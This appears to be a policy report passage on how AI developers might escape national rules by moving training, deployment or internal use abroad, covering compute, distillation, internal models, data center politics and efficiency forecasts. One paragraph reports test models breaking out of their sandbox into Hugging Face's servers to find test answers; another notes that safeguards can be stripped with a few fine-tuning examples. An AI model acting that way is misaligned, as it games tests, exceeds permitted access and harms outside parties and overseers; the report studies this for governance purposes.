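| Work | Connection | Likely penalty | Notable public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Ordinary internet | Small | INTELLECT-2, 32 billion parameters |
| Pre-training at a few large sites, with an exchange at every step | Dedicated fiber | Up to 5 percent more time | Nvidia's test with 340 billion parameters |
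| Pre-training at about eight sites, with rare exchanges | A few Gbps for a mid-sized model | Between almost nothing and 50 percent more compute | Google's 12-billion-parameter model in four regions |
| Pre-training at thousands of tiny sites | Home internet | Years of training and billions of dollars | None near the frontier |

Most public training runs that crossed borders were small. A European project has planned to train a 14-billion-parameter model on public supercomputers at three or more institutions, according to slides from the *boom scaling laws workshop 2025*. Training on the planned 11 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as Covenant-72B but only a thousandth as much as a frontier run.

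With the full 50 percent penalty, a developer would need about 435,000 H100e to complete 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 54,000 at each of eight sites. Many more countries could host a site with 54,000 H100e than one with 290,000. Epoch AI estimates that in April 2026, DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100e, nearly enough to complete the run alone. Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, had 84,000, and the Start Campus site in Sines, Portugal, had 32,000. Together, the three sites could complete the run in about 110 days with the same penalty, if they served no other customers.

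But distributed training only combines chips that already exist, and many of the chips abroad have American owners or users. Oracle owns the chips in Batam, and Microsoft uses those in Sines. Epoch AI names no owner or user for Nusajaya, but local companies in Malaysia and Indonesia now need a US license to buy advanced chips. A developer that combined these three sites to escape US government control would still depend on that government for new hardware, and would need more hardware than at a single site.

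China has more to gain, because it makes some of its own chips. Horinger, Bayin Ulanqab and Alibaba's Zhangbei campus together have computing power equivalent to about 330,000 H100s. If Huawei's chips reached their rated speed, the three sites could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in three to four and a half months. That would help Chinese developers work around US export controls, but an American company trying to avoid a safety rule could hardly move its training there.

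## Is arbitrage then confined to deployment and release?

Arbitrage is not entirely confined to deployment and release, because some of the most important ways around the rules lie elsewhere. A developer can keep a powerful model for internal use, other people can retrain published weights almost anywhere, and a company in a third country can train its own model on another model's answers. A developer can move deployment and release far more easily than training, but the move often achieves little, because the main AI laws apply based on where the customer is.

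### Why a finished model is easy to move

Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a model with a trillion parameters, whereas a training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 290,000 of them for 100 days. Serving millions of people takes many more chips, but they do not have to be in one place. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which found that cloud companies offered AI chips in 30 countries in early 2024. Most of those countries could probably host at least a small service.

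Developers can also open or close a service in individual countries by checking users' internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards. OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023, after the Italian data protection authority intervened, and restored it four weeks later.

Governments can order a shutdown too, and it may affect more users than the order covers. On June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A developer can tell roughly where its customers are but not their nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer.

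An American developer can therefore choose freely where to offer its models only as long as Washington allows it.

### Choosing where to offer a model

Developers have launched some models later in Europe than in the United States. The best evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest EU rate, at about 26 percent.

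The rules developers seem to have been avoiding were mostly about personal data, especially its use in training. Products that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text-only products. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but its data end three months before the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

A short delay costs much less than leaving a market. Suppose Larch, the invented Californian developer, earns 20 percent of its revenue in the EU. Leaving would cost it that revenue every year, more than six times the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover. Holding back one new model for 71 days, as Anthropic did with the web version of Claude 3 Opus in 2024, would cost at most 4 percent of one year's revenue. The loss would be far smaller if European customers kept paying for the older models.

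A developer can also serve customers in a country with strict rules from data centers elsewhere. This may help it avoid rules that depend on where the chips or the weights are, such as a copyright claim over imported weights, but it does not help against rules that protect the customer. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority questioned DeepSeek, whose chatbot stored users' data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data anyway. DeepSeek had no data center in Italy, but it reached Italian users partly through Apple's and Google's app stores.

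### How to tell arbitrage from ordinary delay

A company that withholds a model from Europeans is withdrawing from part of its market. This is arbitrage only if Europeans still get the model, for instance from a foreign server. By this standard, most of the late launches in the GovAI study were not arbitrage, even when a law caused the delay.

The study counts 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a main cause unrelated to law, such as a shortage of chips, missing language support or an unfinished product.

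The researchers had to rely on public sources, and a company's own explanation is weak evidence. Blaming a regulation sounds better than admitting that a product isn't ready, and it may help the company lobby against the rule. When Apple postponed its AI features in the EU in 2024, it cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that might have forced it to open its system to rivals. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, asked whether Apple also had strategic reasons and found the link between the delay and Apple's concerns unclear.

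Comparisons give better evidence. Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus to European and American software developers on the same day, and only the web version reached Europe late. A general shortage of chips would probably have delayed both. Britain's data protection law is close to the EU's, but its regulators clarified sooner how the law applies to language models, and it had fewer delays. This suggests that companies were reacting more to uncertainty and enforcement than to the text of the law. A launch soon after a regulator's decision also points to the law as the cause. To show arbitrage, an investigator would need evidence that the company kept supplying the same customers by another route, and ideally internal documents that give the reason.

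In the first five months of 2026, the four companies released every public model in Europe without delay. They limited a few models to selected organizations, mainly because of what the models could do in cybersecurity or biology. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) is about this kind of restricted access. Such a wait is weak evidence about the effects of European regulation. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now keep more frontier AI out of Europe than European rules do.

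### Publishing weights and training them further

If a country banned publishing the weights of large models, a developer could have a foreign subsidiary upload them, and anyone in the country with the ban could then download them. No well-documented case of this seems to exist, probably because hardly any country has such a ban.

The closest example is Meta's license for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from April 2025 that can process images. The license gives no rights to people who live in the EU or to companies based there, although they may use products that others build with the models. Meta thus formally stayed out of the European market, but the files remained on websites that Europeans can visit.

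Publishing weights has drawbacks that do not depend on the country. Other companies can run the model and sell access to it, so the developer loses part of its market everywhere. The developer also cannot withdraw the model. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours, but that would have been impossible if the weights had been published and copied to thousands of computers.

Once the weights are public, the next stage of training can happen almost anywhere. Further training typically takes about 1 percent of the original compute. For a 10^26 FLOP model, that is 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could complete in 29 days at 40 percent utilization. Removing a model's safety training takes far less compute. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024), who weakened the safeguards of one of OpenAI's models with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's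 own service for customizing models, so the weakness is not limited to open weights. But a company can monitor its own service for abuse, which it can't do once others have downloaded the weights.

Compute thresholds do not cover changes this small. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the change is significant, and the usual threshold is a third of the original training compute. Gomes points out that the most dangerous changes are among those that need the least compute, so they fall far below any such threshold.

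Gomes concludes from this that limits on open weights could make matters worse, because people who lost legal access would turn to informal channels and foreign suppliers, where nobody could supervise them. His evidence is mostly indirect, including chip smuggling since 2022 and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would evade a limit on open weights or how dangerous those people would be. Gomes would rather build the safeguards into the chips, which could report what they are running. Such a system would again depend on who makes and sells the chips, and millions of existing chips lack the feature.

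Further training abroad is a limited exception to the argument against flight. It can add skills to a model or remove its safeguards, but it starts from a model that someone has already trained on a large cluster and chosen to publish. The largest American developers do not publish their best models.

### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, a "teacher" model answers a large number of questions, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model to give similar answers. The student learns much faster than it would from ordinary text because it trains on examples of good answers.

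DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025. It used its R1 model to produce most of about 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open models on them, some from Alibaba and some from Meta. The largest had 70 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them took:

6 × 70 billion × 8 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP

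A hundred H100s could do that in about a day. No compute threshold in force or under serious discussion would apply to such a run on its own.

In that case the teacher was DeepSeek's own model, but the method also works with a competitor's. OpenAI said the same month that it had seen signs of DeepSeek using its models' outputs. OpenAI's terms forbid using those outputs to build rival products. The teacher's developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them. Gomes also lists watermarks in a model's answers and intellectual property lawsuits as possible defenses. None of these works well against a company in a country whose courts are unwilling to help.

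Distillation moves abilities out of a country without moving chips. It does not move the frontier, because the student usually remains weaker than the teacher and somebody still has to train the next teacher. It could, however, help a developer at home. Larch could train a very large model, keep it inside the company, and sell only a small student. The preamble to the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total, but it does not mention the compute used to train the model that generates that data. Larch might therefore argue that its student falls below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and that the teacher was never on the market.

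### Models that never leave the company

Some of the most capable models have no customers. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025, revised 2026), cites a May 2026 estimate by the research organization METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

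Companies often use such models with fewer safeguards than they would put on a public version. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that, unlike a customer's chatbot, can change the company's code or start new training runs. These models may also be most valuable to the company for designing its next ones, so they influence what the public gets later.

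An accident in July 2026 showed that a model can do harm outside the company before anyone sells it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when the models broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of the models was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, but the prototype, which did most of the damage, was not on the market.

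Kwon and Casper compared how three laws and one federal bill treat models that stay inside the company:

| Law or bill | Does it cover purely internal use? | What do officials learn? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Disputed | The company's general safety procedures and any serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" use, which the act does not define | Quarterly risk summaries, and incidents within 15 days |
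| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | Quarterly risk summaries, incidents within 72 hours, and which companies are large developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill, 2025) | Developers must hand over material on request, but the ban on unsafe deployment covers only outside use | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

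The two state laws go furthest, but officials in both states have to take the companies' summaries on trust. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in which an agency needs to know how powerful an internal model is to decide whether the law covers it, but often cannot demand that information until it has shown that the model is covered. Until something goes wrong, an internal model may leave none of the traces that a public model does, such as users' complaints and outside tests.

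#### The dispute over the EU AI Act

Pistillo argues that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, which would bring it under the AI Act. A company normally connects a model to software, data and tools before its staff use it, and the combination is an AI system under the Act. The Act applies to a system that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into such a system, the model should count as being on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

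The other side can cite the same recital, which exempts a model used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes into service, as well as systems built solely for scientific research. No court has ruled on these exemptions, but Pistillo reads the last one as too narrow to cover a model that speeds up commercial AI development.

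Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act applies only where there is a link to Europe. Use by staff in an EU office could be enough, and so could sending a model's research results to colleagues there. Larch could cut both links by blocking its Dublin office from using the internal model and keeping the results in California. It would not have to move any chips or lose any customers. This would be regulatory arbitrage in the full sense, even though the model is neither sold nor publicly released. It would also be easy, though Larch's European engineers would lose their best tool.

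The Commission has asked companies for information despite the legal uncertainty. It sent its first formal requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, according to Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details, including how many incidents there had been and where they affected the EU. Both companies sell other models in Europe, so they have good reason to answer even if the Act does not cover the prototype.

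Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but thinks future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part in that attack. If an internal prototype carried out the same attack alone, the case for a duty to report would probably be weaker.

### Are rules about deployment enough?

Supporters of deployment rules can argue that where a model is trained hardly matters, because every serious developer wants to sell in the large markets. Frontier models are so expensive that few companies could pay for them without American and European customers. A government with a large market can therefore set conditions for developers anywhere in the world. The European Commission can do this without controlling chips. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August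 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

Such rules can also affect what developers do before the sale. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and continue only if the risks are acceptable. A signatory that ignored this while training in Texas or Abu Dhabi could have trouble selling the model in Paris. The two kinds of rule therefore differ less than they seem to for a model that its developer means to sell.

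The main reply is that the worst harm may occur before a model is sold. A thief could steal the weights during training, an internal model could attack outside systems, or a company could use such a model to build a far more powerful successor. A fine or ban afterwards would not undo any of these. Kwon and Casper compare AI with two industries in which oversight begins well before the public is exposed. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug makers must submit their plans before they test a drug on people.

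Some developers also do not need customers soon. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the start that it would sell nothing until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence. Investors have given it billions of dollars. The threat of losing the European market means little to a company with no products, at least until it has built the system that regulators worry about.

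Rules about training would apply before deployment or release, but enforcing them requires someone who can observe the training. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could do this. These companies can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute it has used. They cannot tell what data went into the model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, unless the customer gives them access to its code and data. Some developers own their data centers, so Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to companies that supply their own compute.

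Who is right depends largely on what a developer plans to do with its model. If Larch means to sell the model in Europe, the EU can demand precautions during training and enforce them at the point of sale. If Larch keeps the model to itself but sells other models there, the EU still has power over the company, and a law that applied to everything such a company develops would close most of the gap. If Larch sells nothing in Europe and keeps the model in California, the EU can do very little, and only American authorities could order Larch to stop.

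## Could the concentration of compute weaken in the next few years?

The American share of the world's AI compute will probably shrink only a little by 2031, from about three-quarters to just under 70 percent on one forecast. Compute outside the United States will still grow many times over, and better training methods will let smaller sites train models as strong as today's best. A developer looking for a foreign site will therefore have more options every year, unless it wants to train the strongest model of its time.

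### Power and grid connections

American data centers need electricity faster than the grid can deliver it. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that their demand is growing 19 percent a year while the grid grows 2 percent, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the country has enough electricity but struggles to get it to the right places.

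Planned US data centers would use far more power than those now operating. According to Xinhua's *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (2026), the website Data Center Map lists more than 3,000 operating US data centers that use 49.2 GW, about 400 under construction that would use 69.6 GW, and nearly 1,200 planned ones that would use 276.3 GW. Xinhua also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centers will be 70 GW short of power by 2028. On-site gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear plants would reduce the shortfall to 33 GW, which is still more than 20 sites the size of Colossus 2 would use.

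New power plants also take years to connect. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that in 2024 the median large power project waited 30 months for approval to join the grid, then took another 35 months to start commercial operation. Large transformers, which raise or lower voltage, take more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five.

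Companies have begun to generate their own power. Xinhua reports that xAI has installed eight generators converted from aircraft engines in Mississippi. But on-site power also needs permits, and in New Mexico, local regulators blocked a gas pipeline for a large data center. In September, Oracle warned the developer that it would delay payments if the site was not ready in 2028. Patrizio (2026) reported in July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, that as much as half of the data center capacity planned for 2026 could be late.

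None of this had reduced the American share of new compute by mid-2026, when it was still 78 percent. A delay in Ohio moves compute abroad only if another country can build sooner, and many countries have the same problem.

### Moratoria and the midterm elections

Many Americans oppose data centers because of their noise and their use of power and water. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause large new ones. Governor Hochul's order covers projects above 50 MW, and projects needing more than 12 GW were then seeking grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The pause lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). In early December, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's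 Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

State politicians used to compete for data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found data center incentives in 32 percent of the bills he reviewed in 2025 but only 11 percent of the bills from the 2026 sessions. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*.

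Voters supported tighter controls on data centers in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). A week later, Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned new "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one. In October, the city council of Memphis, where both Colossus sites are, had rejected an 18-month moratorium in a tied vote and passed a 135-day one.

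The elections for governor may matter more. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) classifies 12 of 34 newly elected governors as supporters of a ban or moratorium. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, which host three of the country's five largest AI sites, have all called for pauses or conditions. Analysts told CBS News that the Democratic victories would probably slow construction (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, 2026). According to Combs's *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (2026), OpenAI responded within days with a "community compact" that promised to change how it builds.

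A pause on new data centers would push much computing capacity abroad only if many states adopted one at once or the federal government imposed one. A company that cannot build in New York will look at other states before other countries, and a pause on new sites leaves the existing ones running. Of the 393 members of Congress whose elections had been decided by November 4, 61 supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government, though Data Center Watch points out that campaign promises may not lead to policy.

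Moratoria could still make it easier to escape other rules, because a shortage of power and permits at home would give Larch an ordinary reason to build in Norway.

### The case for building in allied countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW AI data center in each of ten countries, including construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue over 12 years. Their main result is that speed matters most. A one-year delay would cost a US site $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled and $338 million if the site lost state tax incentives.

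Projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States therefore comes second to the Emirates in the model's ranking. Another year of delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well, while building nine months faster would put it first. These rankings leave out the war with Iran. If a long war delayed Emirati projects by a year and raised their costs, the Emirates would fall to sixth.

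The differences in value between countries are small. A site in the Emirates is worth only 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, which is less than a site would gain from 5 percent more revenue. If the model is right, a developer would lose little by building in Finland, and a burdensome American license could easily outweigh that loss. But the estimates rest on debatable assumptions and mostly public data, and they are for a 100 MW site, which is too small for frontier training. The American timeline also assumes a favorable state such as Texas, and the next Texas governor may be less welcoming to data centers.

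The paper argues that no democracy can build all the necessary infrastructure alone, but that allies could combine their land, power and capital and keep authoritarian governments from hosting the most important systems. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of paying subsidies, and to fast-track one another's projects.

They also propose common standards for transparency and incident reporting. If Norway and Canada had the same rules as the United States, Larch would gain no regulatory advantage by training there. But if the allies cooperated only on construction, they would be building the sites that Larch needs for regulatory arbitrage.

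### What the allies have built

Few of the large projects in allied countries have been built yet. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together had less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site. They knew of no major operating cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories" in June 2025, but a year later nobody had begun building one.

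Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives a higher figure for Europe, about 2 GW by the end of 2026. It counts sites of 10 MW or more, including ones that companies expected to finish during the year. Much of the capacity in the table's last column may never be built.

| Place | Operating or being installed | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | About 2 GW, mostly in the Nordic countries | About 19 GW more by 2031, with gigawatt sites in France and Portugal |
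| Canada | About 23,000 GPUs that the company IREN had bought or ordered by September 2025, mainly for British Columbia | Sites of 2.4 and 1.2 GW |
| India | About 38,000 GPUs in a government program in 2025, spread over several companies | Sites of 3, 1 and 1 GW |
| Japan | Up to 15,000 Blackwell chips at the site Tencent rents | Sites of several hundred MW |
| South Korea | No major cluster known in June 2026 | Sites of 3 and 1 GW |
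| Australia | No major cluster known in June 2026 | Sites of several hundred MW and at least one of about 1 GW |

None of the clusters listed for Canada, India or Japan could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Construction in India can also be slow. The American company Colt opened a 100 MW data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land, whereas the first 147 MW of Stargate Abilene took 13 months.

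A gigawatt site will be less impressive by the time it opens. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continues, the largest site at the end of 2028 will have about 7 GW, roughly seven times as much as a new 1 GW site in France.

### A forecast of regional shares

Europe 2031 estimates that the world's AI data center capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 373 GW in 2031. The table shows how its default forecast divides this capacity, and what would change if Europe tried to triple its share.

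| Region | Share in 2031 | Capacity in 2031 | Share with a much more ambitious European policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | About 255 GW | About 60% |
| China | 15% | 56 GW | 13 to 14% |
| Europe | Just over 5% | About 21 GW | 15% |
| All others | 11% | 41 GW | Slightly under 11% |

The world's total computing power depends on how many chips factories can make. Europe 2031 assumes that its annual growth will slow from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold in 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. About 700 of these machines should exist by then. If half of their running time went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 GW of them between 2026 and 2031, so the forecast is physically possible.

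The regional shares are less certain. Europe's share rises to 8 percent in 2028 and then falls again, assuming that companies build most of what they have announced and that policy does not change. The gigawatt projects that the forecast lists for the rest of the world add up to less than 24 GW, so 17 GW would have to come from smaller or still unannounced sites. Measuring in gigawatts also overstates China's share of computing power, because its chips are less efficient. Europe 2031 estimates China's current share at about 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e.

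Even with these uncertainties, the absolute amount of capacity abroad matters more for relocation than its share of the world total. In the forecast, about 118 GW is outside the United States in 2031, almost four times the world's total capacity at the start of 2026. About 62 GW of that is outside China as well. American companies will probably own or rent much of this 62 GW, so US influence could fall more slowly than the share of chips on US soil.

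### Chips that the United States does not control

Most data centers abroad will continue to depend on chips covered by US export rules. China's own production, led by Huawei, is the main exception. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would come to about 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would produce just under 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

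Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and China makes little of it. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese HBM, 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and 430,000 depend on smuggled HBM and a stockpile of Samsung's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

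China's processors are also behind. Export controls keep the best lithography machines out of the country, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits only half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of that kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

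Four percent of Nvidia's output is still a lot of compute. If Huawei's chips ran at their rated speed in large clusters, this year's production could complete three simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP each in 100 days. China can therefore do some frontier-scale training without American permission, although its companies also need these chips to serve customers. Few will be left to sell abroad, and those would be little use to Larch. Blablová and Rahman write that US export controls effectively blacklist Chinese AI hardware worldwide.

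### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the shortage of land and grid power by putting data centers in space. In May 2025 China launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing network of 2,800. That November the American startup Starcloud launched a single H100 and trained a very small language model on it. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centers. The computing power in orbit is far below the 290,000 H100e needed for a frontier run.

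Training in space would still be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. Larch's imagined license for training runs on US soil might not cover a satellite, but Congress could easily extend it. Congress extended patent law this way in 1990, by treating inventions used on American spacecraft as if they were used in the United States.

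### The frontier and a fixed capability

Whether compute is becoming less concentrated also depends on the model in question. Keeping up with the frontier takes several times more compute every year, but developers need less and less compute to reach a fixed capability, such as the ability to do everything that the best model of late 2026 can do.

According to a widely quoted figure from Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

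But this figure measures the cost of using a model, not of training one. Roodman and Bye recorded the cost per question of the cheapest model that could reach a given score. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. That price can fall because of better chips or lower profit margins, but also because a developer spends more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can make a model about 10 times cheaper to run.

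#### A worked example for training

A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, cited in the same paper, provides a better figure for this purpose. It compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold drop each year.

Suppose that the best model of late 2026 took 10^27 FLOP, which 290,000 H100e can complete in 100 days. The number needed to train an equally good model later would be:

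H100e needed = 290,000 ÷ 2^(months ÷ 8.4)

| Date | Halving every 14.3 months | Halving every 8.4 months | Halving every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 290,000 | 290,000 | 290,000 |
| Late 2027 | 162,000 | 108,000 | 46,000 |
| Late 2028 | 91,000 | 40,000 | 7,200 |
| Late 2029 | 51,000 | 15,000 | 1,100 |

On the middle estimate, a site with 40,000 H100e could train a model of today's strength in late 2028. Huawei's Horinger campus already has twice that, and the site that Tencent rents in Japan has almost as much. The 13-fold figure does not apply to training, and using it would lower the estimate for the same date to only 1,700 H100e.

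The run would also cost much less. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Together with the better methods, this would reduce the cost to roughly $115 million in two years.

#### How reliable is the rate?

Researchers disagree widely about how fast training is becoming more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a yearly gain of tenfold or more is possible, and changing some doubtful statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much models improved each year with training compute held fixed, and its fastest estimate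 was 16 times its slowest.

At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. At the resulting rate, the requirement would fall from 290,000 H100e to under 5,000 in one year. This rate describes developers catching up to a capability that others have already reached, as in the example. But developers who catch up may train on a stronger model's answers, and their totals do not include the compute that went into that model.

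Progress may also be slower at small sites. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that 88 percent of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) come from methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run. For a tiny run of 10^18 FLOP, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled only about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. This is less of an obstacle in the example, where the runs stay above 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the middle estimate. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle, because a newcomer in Country B would not know the best unpublished methods, though Larch could bring its own.

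#### What cheaper training does to a threshold

If a government mainly worries about the most capable model in the world, more efficient training methods change little. At the recent rate of growth, a frontier run in late 2028 will take 16 to 25 times as much compute as one in 2026, and its developer will have the more efficient methods too. A site with 40,000 H100e would be far too small for that run.

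The number of places where someone can train a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a biological weapon, grows every year. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a government worried about such an ability therefore has to keep lowering its compute threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. This would eventually become impossible, for instance if one consumer graphics card were enough to train the model. Such a card can already run open models that trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, but training those models took far more hardware.

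On the middle estimate, by the spring of 2029, about 28 months from now, training a model of today's strength will take less than 10^26 FLOP. If the imagined license's threshold had not changed by then, Larch could train the model in Texas instead of going abroad to avoid the license.
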